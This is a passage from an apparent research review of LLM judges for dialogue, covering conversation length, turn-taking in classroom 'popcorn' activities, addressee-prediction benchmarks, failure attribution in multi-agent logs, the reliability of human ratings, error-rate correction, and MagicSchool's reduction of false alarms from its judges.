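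These are poor results. A much simpler program reached 0.58 on content and 0.41 on style by turning each line into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the two lists are.

Length is unlikely to be the reason, though. The conversation before the judged line averaged 560 characters, or roughly 100 words, and the line itself averaged 245 characters. Any recent model can easily read that much text.

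Some of the failure comes from the prompts. None of them includes a question about style, yet Subasic and colleagues compare the judge's output with people's ratings of style. As printed, the prompt for a yes or no with an explanation is about whether the "continuation" seems natural and human, but the line labeled "continuation" is the professional writer's, not the model's. But better prompts might not have helped much. When the researchers gave the judge the human raters' instructions, the correlations were slightly lower still, at 0.36 for content and 0.21 for style.

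The human raters agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.33), which also made their ratings hard to match. The judge's yes-or-no verdict matched the most common human rating 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but only about 76% of the time when no more than two did. Reasonableness ratings clustered together, as in the emotional-support conversations, because people found most lines reasonable whichever model had written them. This left little variation for a judge to predict.

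Subasic and colleagues repeated the content test on two other collections, and the judges' performance didn't consistently rise or fall with conversation length. The yes-or-no judge did worst on the shortest conversations, from LLM Arena, which mostly have one or two turns (0.32), and best on Topical-Chat excerpts with five or seven turns before the judged line (0.57). The 1-to-5 judge did about equally well on both (0.41 and 0.39) and worst on the writers' dialogues. The collections also differ in subject and in how the researchers chose the reference lines, and these differences could hide an effect of length.

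### An experiment that would isolate length

Researchers can test this by varying the length of a conversation while keeping the flaw the same. They could start with a few hundred short conversations that each contain one flaw, confirmed by people. They could then add sound exchanges on the same subject, so that the flawed exchange appears word for word in conversations of 5, 10, 20 and 40 exchanges. People would have to check the added exchanges, because models that get worse in long conversations are likely to introduce new flaws. The transcripts would then be finalized before any judge reads them, so a decline in a participant's performance couldn't be mistaken for a decline in the judge's.

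The flaw should come early in some versions and late in others. For contradictions and forgotten instructions, the distance to the earlier statement should vary separately from the total length, since a judge may catch the flaw in a 40-exchange conversation when the two statements are next to each other but miss it when they are 30 exchanges apart. Some versions should add the same number of words in a few long exchanges, to separate the effect of more text from the effect of more turns. The set also needs conversations without flaws at every length, because otherwise a judge that reports a flaw in every long transcript would look accurate.

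To compare a judge's reliability across conversation lengths, the question it is given must be equally easy to guess at every length. Asking it to find the flawed turn doesn't work, because a random guess is right one time in 5 with five exchanges and one time in 40 with forty. A question such as "Does the assistant contradict itself?" meets the condition because it has two possible answers at any length. An overall score would not work, because one bad answer out of forty may deserve a smaller penalty than one out of five.

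People should answer the same question about a sample of conversations at each length, because they may also miss more in long transcripts. The judges should come from several model families, and none of them should have written the conversations. About 300 flawed conversations at each length would give a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. If judges missed more of the same flaws as the conversations got longer, length would be a cause of their errors. If their accuracy held steady up to 40 exchanges, something other than length would have to explain their poor results on whole conversations of that size.

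## Do several speakers and turn-taking rules mislead judges?

When two people talk, it is obvious who is being addressed and who will probably speak next. With three or more speakers, a reader has to track who spoke, to whom, who may choose the next speaker and which turn-taking rule applies. A model can get any of these wrong, whether it is selecting speakers in a simulation or grading the transcript afterwards.

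In tests, models are fairly good at guessing who will speak next in a meeting but worse than people at telling whom an utterance is for. Nobody appears to have measured how often a classroom convention such as popcorn misleads a speaker selector or a judge.

### Who may speak next

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, used recordings of natural talk to work out how people take turns. Speakers build their turns from units such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word. Whenever a unit could be complete, the turn can pass to someone else, and these rules apply in order:

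1. If the speaker has chosen the next speaker, for example by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak. Nobody else does.
2. If the speaker hasn't chosen anyone, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the same rules apply at the next possible ending.

The order keeps two people from having a right to the same turn. Without it, the person the speaker chose and a volunteer could both claim the turn.

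These turn-taking rules let anyone speak next, but Sacks and colleagues noticed that the next speaker is more likely to be the person who spoke just before the current one. People often respond to a remark by asking its speaker to repeat or explain it, which gives that speaker the next turn.

Lessons usually follow different turn-taking rules from ordinary conversation. McHoul (1978), in *The organization of turns at formal talk in the classroom*, adapted the conversational rules to formal lessons, where the teacher controls most of the turns. Ingram and Elliott (2014), in *Turn taking and ‘wait time’ in classroom interactions*, compared both sets of rules with 17 maths lessons at four English secondary schools. Most of the talk followed McHoul's rules, but in some situations the classes switched to the rules of ordinary conversation. A reader therefore can't apply one set of rules to a whole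 lesson.

The table compares the two sets of rules with popcorn.

| Situation | Ordinary conversation | Formal lesson | Popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher names a student | That student speaks | That student speaks | That student speaks |
| The teacher stops without naming anyone | Whoever starts first | The teacher goes on | The student whose turn it is |
| A student stops without naming anyone | Whoever starts first | The teacher has first right to speak | The same student, who still has to pick someone |
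| A student names another student | The named student | No cases in either study | The named student |

Neither McHoul nor Ingram and Elliott found a case of a student choosing another student to speak. In popcorn, students choose who speaks next, so a model that has learned how lessons normally go will have learned the wrong rule for it.

### A popcorn round, turn by turn

In this constructed example, a class is reading a three-line program. As in EducaSim, a selector predicts from a teacher's perspective who is most likely to respond, but here it runs after every turn.

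| What happens | Who should speak next | How the selector could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The teacher announces popcorn. Each student will explain one line and then pick who explains the next. She names Maya to start. | Maya | It treats the announcement as an invitation to everyone and returns the whole class |
| 2. Maya explains that the first line makes an empty list, and picks Leo. | Leo | It waits for the teacher, or picks the student a teacher would call on |
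| 3. Leo begins, "The second line, um", and stops. | Leo | It returns nobody, or replaces Leo with someone more likely to know |
| 4. Sam, who is eager, cuts in with "It's a loop!" | Leo | It accepts Sam as the new speaker and lets him continue or pick someone |
| 5. The teacher says, "Hang on, Sam. Leo still has it." | Leo | It picks Sam, the first student she names |
| 6. Leo says the line is a loop that fills the list, "like Sam said", and picks Priya. | Priya | It picks Sam, whom Leo has also named |
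| 7. Priya explains that the third line prints the list. | The teacher | It has Priya pick someone else, although there are no lines left |

Maya has picked Leo, so the next turn is his under the popcorn rule, as it would be in ordinary conversation. Two common patterns wrongly suggest the teacher instead. In a formal lesson the teacher usually speaks after a student, and the bias that Sacks and colleagues describe also favours her because she spoke just before Maya.

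The wording of the prompt becomes a problem when Leo hesitates. The selector is told to pick the student most likely to respond, which is probably Sam, because his persona describes him as eager. Picking Sam could follow the prompt correctly and still be wrong, because the popcorn rule determines who is allowed to speak.

EducaSim may have a more basic problem. Mohne and colleagues write that the system chooses a speaker and generates a student's response after the teacher's input. If the selector runs only then, Maya could pick Leo to speak next, but no student would respond until the teacher spoke again. The developers list better support for multi-turn dialogue as an area for improvement.

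They warn that popcorn and think-pair-share can confuse the system, but they report no test of either, and there appears to be no published failure rate for any other selector. The table therefore lists possible errors, some of which may be rare. A test would be easy to score because each turn of a popcorn round has one right answer. A developer could write a few hundred rounds with different names and interruptions and count the mistakes.

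### What a grader could misread

A judge can see the order of speakers in the finished transcript, but it has to work out why each person spoke. In a formal lesson, it can usually assume that a student spoke because the teacher called on them. That assumption would often be wrong in the popcorn round, where the teacher chose only Maya. Maya chose Leo, Leo chose Priya, and Sam spoke without being chosen.

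Suppose the rubric includes the question "Did the teacher bring quieter students into the discussion?" A judge might see Leo speaking and credit the teacher with calling on him, when it was Maya who picked him. The teacher does deserve credit for choosing the activity and for protecting Leo's turn when Sam interrupted. The same mistake can count against a teacher if the students keep picking their friends and the judge concludes that she ignored everyone else.

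In a simulator, the selector's errors can also lower the teacher's grade. If the selector had let Sam keep talking after he interrupted, the transcript would show a class that broke the teacher's rule, and a judge might blame her for poor management. EducaSim's feedback could be wrong in the same way, because it reports each speaker's share of the talk and whether each student spoke, which both depend on whom the selector picked.

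Silence is even harder to interpret. In ordinary conversation, people tolerate about one second of it, according to research that Ingram and Elliott review. Teachers can pause for longer because students aren't normally allowed to take over the turn, and many teachers do so deliberately. Studies of this "wait time" found that students gave longer answers and explained their reasoning more often when teachers waited. One review linked pauses of more than three seconds to higher achievement in science and maths.

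Most transcripts leave out the length of a pause. When nobody responds in EducaSim, a line of text marks the entire class as silent. A judge can't tell from that line whether the students are thinking or have lost interest, and it might mark the teacher down for giving them time. The same problem arises when Leo hesitates and the teacher says nothing until Sam interrupts. She could have been waiting for Leo, or she could have missed that he was stuck. The length of the pause would help a judge decide, but it might not be enough.

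### Why think-pair-share doesn't fit one transcript

Popcorn has one speaker at a time, but in the pair stage of think-pair-share, a class of six splits into three simultaneous conversations. A transcript is a single list of utterances, so whoever produces it has to impose one order on the three conversations.

Sorting the lines by time mixes the pairs' conversations together. For example, Maya asks Leo why the loop stops at four, and the next line is Sam telling Priya that he has finished. If the judge reads Sam's line as a reply to Maya, Sam seems rude and Maya seems to get no answer. Leo's reply may be six lines later. Two judges in the earlier shuffle test preferred a jumbled conversation to an intact one by another model, so a judge may not treat the apparent disorder as a fault.

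Printing one pair's conversation after another keeps questions and answers together, but it hides that the pairs were talking at the same time. Sam and Priya might seem to be ignoring a point Maya made earlier in the transcript, when they couldn't hear her. The teacher, who may have been walking from pair to pair, would seem to disappear for long stretches. Leaving out the pair work would be worse for grading, because the judge would see a long silence followed by well-prepared answers, but not the discussion that produced them.

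The person speaking in the final reports also may not be the one who had the idea. If Maya says, "We thought the list was empty at first", the idea may have been Leo's. A judge that gives Maya all the credit would then underrate Leo, and nothing in the whole-class part of the transcript would reveal the mistake.

A speaker selector has a similar problem. EducaSim's selector can return one student, the whole class or nobody, so it can't pick a next speaker for each of three pairs. A better prompt wouldn't fix this, because the simulator would need a separate conversation for each pair and a record of who could hear what.

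### Guessing the next speaker and the addressee

Studies of real conversations give some idea of how well models handle the skills involved. For *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) recorded groups of three people talking in Japanese about topics such as which city should replace Tokyo as the capital. In five of the discussions, they labelled whether each turn was addressed to a particular person. Only 75 of the 387 turns were, and anyone could speak after the rest.

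GPT-4o received the current turn and the five before it, and had to name the addressee or answer that there was none. It was right 80.9% of the time, but always answering "none" would have been right 80.6% of the time. GPT-4o identified the right person in only 9 of the 75 turns that had a particular addressee.

The model did well when a speaker asked, "What do you think, Ochi-san?" It missed a question about Nagoya meant for the person who had been about to recommend that city. It also missed a remark correcting what another participant had just said. The speaker was looking at that participant, which a transcript doesn't show. Choosing the previous speaker would have given the right answer for the correction but not for the Nagoya question.

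GPT-4o also had to predict which of two people would speak next. It scored 46%, and chance was 50%. The test had fewer than 400 turns, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o did worse than chance, and it may have been guessing.

Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, got better results from the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded English meetings. In the ten meetings they used, four people play members of a design team. They compared language models with older systems trained for the task and with 12 people who watched some of the recordings.

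For each utterance, people and models could name more than one possible next speaker. The researchers scored only the points where the speaker changed. They used F1, which combines how often the named candidates are right with how often the real next speaker is among them.

| All ten meetings | Addressee (% correct) | Next speaker (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 47.6 | 25.0 |
| Best trained system for each task | 56.4 | 40.3 |
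| Qwen3-14B, text only | 52.3 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, audio and video | 55.7 | 47.7 |

(The baseline always answers "the group" for the addressee and guesses at random among the four people for the next speaker.)

The language models in the table were clearly better than the trained systems at predicting the next speaker, though two smaller multimodal models were not. The trained systems were a weak baseline because they were given only who had spoken last and a few facts about the current utterance, such as its length and whether it contained "you". The language models were given the whole conversation up to that point.

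On the two meetings that human subjects also watched, they predicted the next speaker with an F1 of 60.1. Qwen3-14B scored higher, and Gemini scored about the same, at 57.7. People identified the addressee correctly 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini, the better of the two models.

The comparison with people probably favours the models. The human subjects were not native English speakers and had to remember earlier remarks that the models could reread. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may underestimate human ability. If so, the models' lead on the next speaker could shrink or disappear, and the human lead on the addressee would grow.

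### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-4o's score of 46% is below its chance level of 50%, while Qwen3-14B's score of 51.1 is about twice its chance level of 25, so the two scores can't be compared directly. F1 also allows for several candidates, whereas GPT-4o could name only one.

The models differed too. GPT-4o is older than Qwen3-14B and was told to output only a label. Qwen3-14B could reason before answering, and its F1 fell from 51.1 to 48.1 when reasoning was switched off.

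GPT-4o had five earlier turns as context, while the models in the meeting study had everything said so far. When Fukuda and colleagues removed all the earlier utterances, Qwen3-14B's F1 dropped to 36.9. Adding back one or two utterances recovered much of the loss, and the score kept improving up to about 40 utterances. A limit of five turns would therefore have hurt GPT-4o's performance, but it probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

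The type of conversation may matter as much. The meetings have a project manager and other fixed roles, which make some speakers easier to predict. In one example, Qwen3-14B's output mentioned that one participant had been leading the meeting and that another hadn't said much lately. A model has fewer clues when three people chat about a new capital with no assigned roles and no need to reach a decision. The languages also differed, and neither study can separate these causes.

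A classroom has a leader, so the meeting results may be the better guide to ordinary lessons. They are a poor guide to popcorn, where a student can pick someone who has said nothing all day. People in the meeting study also found the next speaker harder to predict when participation was more even (a correlation of −0.39), and Gemini tended to do worse at the same moments people found difficult. Teachers usually want even participation, so selectors may be least accurate in good discussions.

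The addressee results matter more for a grader than the next-speaker results, since the transcript already shows who spoke next. Unlike the models in the two studies, a grader can also read the reply, which often shows whom the previous utterance was for.

Better use of video could also help. When Fukuda and colleagues added labels showing what the speaker was looking at, Qwen3-14B's F1 for predicting the next speaker rose from 51.1 to 67.7. Gemini improved too, although it already had the video, so it evidently wasn't using all the information in it. In the Japanese study, however, automatic estimates of gaze made GPT-4o less accurate. Label quality may explain the difference, because people made the gaze labels for the meetings.

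### Who said what

A judge also has to connect remarks by the same person. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with recordings of dinner parties, meetings, two-person chats and scenes from the TV series *Friends*. Some questions were about content and had short answers, such as a place or an object. Others were true-or-false questions about whether the same person had said or done two different things.

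Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.8% of the content questions correctly when it had an accurate transcript with every speaker labelled. On the same-speaker questions, it scored 57.9% and Mistral 7B scored 54.1%, which is only slightly better than guessing if true and false answers are about equally common. Errors in recognizing speech or identifying voices can't explain these scores, because both models were given text with the speakers' names already in it.

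Speaker labels may not solve the problem. A transcript could put Leo's name beside both his hesitation and his later explanation, and a judge could still fail to detect that he recovered.

The result may not apply to the models that developers now use as judges. Kwon and colleagues gave the accurate transcripts only to two small models. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on just 100 audio samples, so these models also had to tell the voices apart. Both scored close to 50%.

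Kwon and colleagues' results give some reason to think that larger models help, though they doubt that size alone will fix the problem. With the same automatic transcripts, Mistral's score rose from 54.9% with 7 billion parameters to 65.4% with 24 billion. GPT-4o wrote the same-speaker questions and their answers from the original transcripts, and human reviewers kept 7,947 of the 8,020 that passed automatic checks. This suggests that GPT-4o could usually follow the speakers in a written transcript, although writing a question around a known answer is easier than answering someone else's question.

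More than half of the same-speaker questions come from two-person conversations, so the low scores can't be due only to the number of speakers. Measuring the effect of group size would require separate results for two, three and four speakers, using conversations of similar length and difficulty.

### Which agent caused the failure

Engineers have a similar problem with multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide a task. One might browse the web while another reads files. When the system gives a wrong answer, someone has to read the log to find out which agent caused the error.

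Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether models could do this. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built SimClass.) Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. They define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If $\tau$ is the original run, $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and later steps adjusted to match, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the error is decisive when

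$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If there are several such errors, the earliest one counts. A judge must name that step and the agent who took it.

The judge either read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

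Every agent in these logs is labeled and only one acts at a time, so the logs avoid many of the difficulties of a classroom. The hard part is working out which action led to the outcome, and people found this difficult too. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that the low scores come mostly from insisting on a single right answer. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, shares its name with an unrelated test of voice agents in group discussions. Three experts independently marked every step that contributed to a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might object when an agent writes code before searching the web, while another considers that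 a reasonable way to start.

In and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. They ran each model three times and ranked its answers the same way. They compared the two rankings using nDCG, a measure that gives the most weight to the top places and equals 1 for a perfect match. On logs from a hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On shorter logs from automatically designed systems, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings.

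These results show that models can find many of the steps that experts object to. But In and colleagues used newer models, combined several runs and gave partial credit, so the old benchmark may not have caused all of the earlier failures. A fair test of their explanation would score the same models' answers both ways.

The classroom example is easier in one respect, because Maya's words show who picked Leo. Any competent reader should give the same answer, and a judge that gives a different one has made a mistake. Deciding whose remark sent a discussion off course is much more like finding the cause of a failed task, and experienced teachers might well disagree about it.

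## Can human ratings settle whether a judge is right?

If experienced teachers disagree about a discussion, no judge can agree with all of them. So when a judge's verdicts don't match human raters' verdicts, the judge may be bad, the question may be ambiguous, or the raters may be inconsistent. Researchers can often tell which by checking the raters.

If several people rate the same conversations and nearly all agree, a judge that disagrees with them is probably wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a 2026 test of two LLM judges, the nine human raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Noise in the human ratings is therefore unlikely to explain a large disagreement between a judge and these raters.

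When raters disagree, researchers can ask them to rate some of the conversations again a few weeks later. Raters who change their own verdicts are inconsistent, and adding more raters helps with that. But if raters repeat their verdicts and still differ from one another, they probably understand the question differently. Adding more raters then doesn't help much, because the average mixes answers to different questions.

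### The highest agreement a judge could reach

In the group-chat study, people called 21% of the comparisons a tie and the judges called almost none, which put chance agreement at 39.5%. A judge that never called a tie but otherwise always picked the same winner as people would still match them only 79% of the time, for a kappa of 0.65. GPT-5.2 matched people 47.3% of the time, for a kappa of 0.13, close to the 0.14 that Samanta and colleagues report.

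The chance level of 39.5% assumes that either the judge or the people chose conversations A and B equally often. Samanta and colleagues balanced the order of the conversations, so this assumption is reasonable. If both the judge and the people had favoured A by 60 to 40, chance agreement would be 41% and kappa 0.11.

Samanta and colleagues call the judges' agreement with people no better than chance, comparing it with 50%, which would be the right baseline only if people never chose a tie. GPT-5.2's published percentage fits 71 matches in 150 pairs, but only about 118 of those pairs weren't ties, and on those it agreed with people 60% of the time. The true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 69%, so GPT-5.2 probably did better than chance, though not by much.

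The rate at which people agree with each other is a fairer target than 79%. If two people each choose a tie 21% of the time and otherwise choose A and B equally often, they agree by chance in 36% of cases. The human raters' reported kappa of 0.29 then corresponds to about 54% agreement, compared with GPT-5.2's 47%. Disagreement among people therefore explains only part of the judges' poor result.

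### Reliable ratings of different things

For scores on a scale, the ceiling on a judge's correlation with human raters depends on the raters' reliability, meaning how consistently they score the same conversation. If their errors are random, the scores of a judge that measured the quality perfectly would correlate with theirs at about the square root of the reliability. The table applies this to the classroom studies, treating each ICC as the reliability of the scores.

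| What people rated | ICC | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of simulated science discussions | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Coherence of simulated maths discussions | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Real lessons in Texas, scored with a rubric | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Individual teacher and student moves in the Texas lessons | 0.57 to 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.92 |

GPT-4o's correlation with the coherence ratings that Asano and colleagues used reached 0.71 in science, not far below the ceiling, but only 0.42 in maths. Noisy ratings therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall in maths. They explain even less in Texas, where people scored the lessons very consistently.

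*Analyzing Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment* reports that the Texas raters agreed more closely on whole lessons than on the individual moves within them. One likely reason is that the rubric caps the count at three instances, so a rater who finds four and another who finds seven give the same score. The rubric is reliable partly because it doesn't record differences like this one, which may matter to someone who wants to know how good the lesson was.

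Whether a judge is right is a question of validity, meaning whether its scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Human ratings can be reliable without being valid, like readings from a bathroom scale that are always five kilos too high.

Reliable groups of people can also give very different ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested Qwen2.5-32B as a judge on 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Across these four qualities, the model's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07.

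The crowdworkers agreed with one another too consistently to have been answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts. Adjusting for noise would therefore leave the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers close to zero. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. Larger versions of the judge agreed more closely with the experts but no more closely with the crowdworkers.

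Narayanan also found that which of 16 programs had written the summary explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article being summarised. Their ratings are therefore useless for choosing a summarisation program, however consistent they are. This doesn't prove that the experts were right. The experts had also seen one another's scores before giving their final ones, which probably made them more consistent.

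A developer comparing two classroom simulators could also check how much human scores vary with the simulator. If the scores vary with the lesson topic but hardly at all with the simulator, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it can choose between the simulators.

### Judges that share an error

Judges can also be reliable without being valid. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of an average pair of judges reduced nine votes to the equivalent of about two independent ones:

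$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

All nine were wrong together on 51 items in the test. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

Using judges from different companies may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and another kind of model built for making decisions tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Possible causes include shared training data, reading the rubric too literally, and disagreement among the human raters, which would mean that some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be doubtful human labels.

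Hardy and Kim tested whether language models' ratings of real maths lessons are better when the models agree. When they kept only the cases in which three models gave the same rating, those ratings often matched students' learning gains less well than individual models' ratings did. Models that agreed more with expert raters didn't match the learning gains better either. Learning gains are a noisy measure, but if a score is meant to predict learning, agreement with experts can't show on its own that it does.

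Expert ratings may not be a reliable standard either. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) describes very low reliability even among experts who rate classroom teaching, and argues that common measures of label quality can miss errors in supposedly "gold" labels.

### Correcting a judge's error rates

If people can say which conversations should pass, a developer can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct its overall pass rate. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. The observed pass rate includes the good conversations it passes correctly and the bad ones it passes by mistake:

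$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true pass rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This correction comes from medical testing, where it turns the share of positive tests into an estimate of how many people have a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and shows how to calculate a confidence interval.

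The correction can require many human labels. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of conversations. The developer then needs about 200 labelled examples, split evenly between good and bad, to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even if the judge grades unlimited conversations. Lee and colleagues also assume that the human raters agree or have settled their disagreements. For a quality like coherence, the developer would first have to decide whose verdict to treat as correct.

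Style bias causes a more serious problem. In this invented example, half of each system's conversations deserve to pass. The judge recognises good conversations equally well for both systems, but it passes more of the second system's bad ones because their wording is polished.

| | Plain system | Polished system |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
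| Observed pass rate | 50% | 65% |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity of 0.75 | 38% | 62% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 50% | 50% |

The developer who pools the human labels from both systems gets a specificity of 0.75. The correction then subtracts the same amount from both observed rates, which leaves the false gap of 15 points unchanged, and divides by 0.65 (0.9 + 0.75 − 1), which widens the gap to 23. The correction makes the comparison worse, even though the pooled error rates are accurate for the two systems taken together.

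*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which this kind of correction made a comparison much worse. On a set of biology exam questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, so a developer would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

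Fiedler doesn't attribute the difference in error rates to style, and any feature that makes one system harder to judge can have the same effect. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was this wide because the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, so the formula divided by a number near zero.

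A developer who wants to use the same error rates for several systems should therefore first measure them separately for each one. Without labels from each system, the developer has to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, which is often what is in doubt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. It acknowledges that the correction depends on a similar assumption, that the error rates are the same throughout.

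The groups can also be students in a trial, as in the Texas coaching study. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight models to rescore essays from a trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated size of the effect varied a lot. GPT-OSS 120B matched the human scores best, with a correlation of 0.73, but its scores gave a rather modest estimate of the effect. This could happen if the model marked down essays from the students who took part.

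### Students as raters of their own talk

All of these methods leave open whose ratings to use. Teachers and researchers usually supply the labels for classroom talk. The preprint *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) argues that students should help validate measures of what they say, because they know things about it that a transcript leaves out.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 label sentences from an eighth-grade maths class as, for example, off-task talk, a question or a mathematical claim. They had chosen the model by comparing its labels with those of six adults, mostly current and former teachers. They then went through the labels with four students, asking what the students had been doing and whether they agreed.

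The students generally agreed with GPT-5.1, but some of their objections show problems that a comparison with adults could miss. Ximena was working on a problem with a friend when she said, "Math pisses me off." GPT-5.1 labelled this off-task. She replied that she had been "talking about math but not in a good way." She was partly objecting to the researchers' definition of off-task talk, which is talk that doesn't concern the task or how to engage with it. An adult could reasonably apply that definition to her remark and agree with the model.

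Diego objected to two of GPT-5.1's labels. When he counted "Sixty. Seventy." aloud, the model labelled it a claim, and he said he was only counting. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues consider this a mistake by the model, since their definitions distinguish counting from claiming. When he said, "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason," GPT-5.1 labelled it both a claim and a disagreement. Diego said it was a guess and asked, "There's no guess?" There was no label for guesses, and the definition of a claim included conjectures, so GPT-5.1 was arguably right under the adults' rules to call it a claim, even though Diego did not mean it as one.

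A better model might fix the counting mistake, but even one that followed the existing definitions perfectly could label Ximena's frustration and Diego's guess in ways that they would consider wrong. To fix those labels, the researchers would have to change what they measure.

The study covers only one classroom, four focal students and two transcripts, and Santos-Deonizio and colleagues say they can't generalise from it. It shows that students can find faults in a set of labels, but not how common those faults are. Students' accounts can also be unreliable, because they may misremember what they meant weeks earlier and few would want to admit to being off-task.

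Students are the best source on what they meant by a remark, but they have no special authority on whether the whole discussion was coherent. A simulated classroom has no real students to ask, so a developer could ask the teacher who took part, or first test the judge on recordings of real classes whose students can comment on the labels.

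## Which repairs work, and what they give up

When a judge's verdicts don't match reliable human ratings, a developer can run the judge several times, rewrite its rubric, add labels to the transcript, or give part of the work to ordinary code. Each repair targets a particular kind of error, and a repair that helps an overly strict judge can make a lenient one worse.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

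MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had judges that were too strict. They check replies from products such as lesson planners and student chatbots, and each judge looks for one fault, such as excessive praise, a factual error or a failure to respond to a student in distress. A flagged reply goes to an analyst, who decides whether the product needs to change. (A separate system watches live conversations.)

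*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges made 2.5 million evaluations in six months and raised 140,000 flags. A second model re-examined the flags and failed to corroborate 94% of them. The second model could have been too lenient, but a later audit of flags on test replies also found that nearly all were false alarms.

The team changed 21 judges in three ways. It ran most of them several times on each reply, with the same model and rubric, and counted a failure only if every run failed the reply. It chose each judge's model separately, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for questions about tone and teaching and GPT-5.4 for maths and structural faults. It also softened most of the rubrics so that only a clear, serious fault would count.

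The team tested the changes on 2,482 replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to difficult prompts and on 570 synthetic severe failures, each an obvious example of one fault. Precision in the table is the share of flags that pointed to a real failure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 replies | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that pointed to a real failure | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
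| Share of replies that the median judge flagged | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Severe failures caught by the worst judge | 73.3% | 100% |

This is a big improvement for the analysts, who now find a real problem behind about half the flags. But 30 of the 43 real failures were cut-off or badly formed replies, which a judge can recognise without understanding a conversation. Without the two judges that check for those faults, only 13 of 58 flags were right, a precision of 22%.

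The two audits also used different methods. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but they used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 earlier ones and may have dismissed some real failures. This may partly explain why the later audit found more real failures even though the judges raised far fewer flags. Another likely reason is that the team added tougher wording about priority faults to nine of the rubrics. The team also chose its settings based on results from the same 2,482 replies, so the judges may do worse on new ones.

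The judges caught all 570 severe cases, but the team had deliberately left out borderline ones, so the result doesn't show how many moderate failures the judges now miss. Some samples are also small. One judge had only 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

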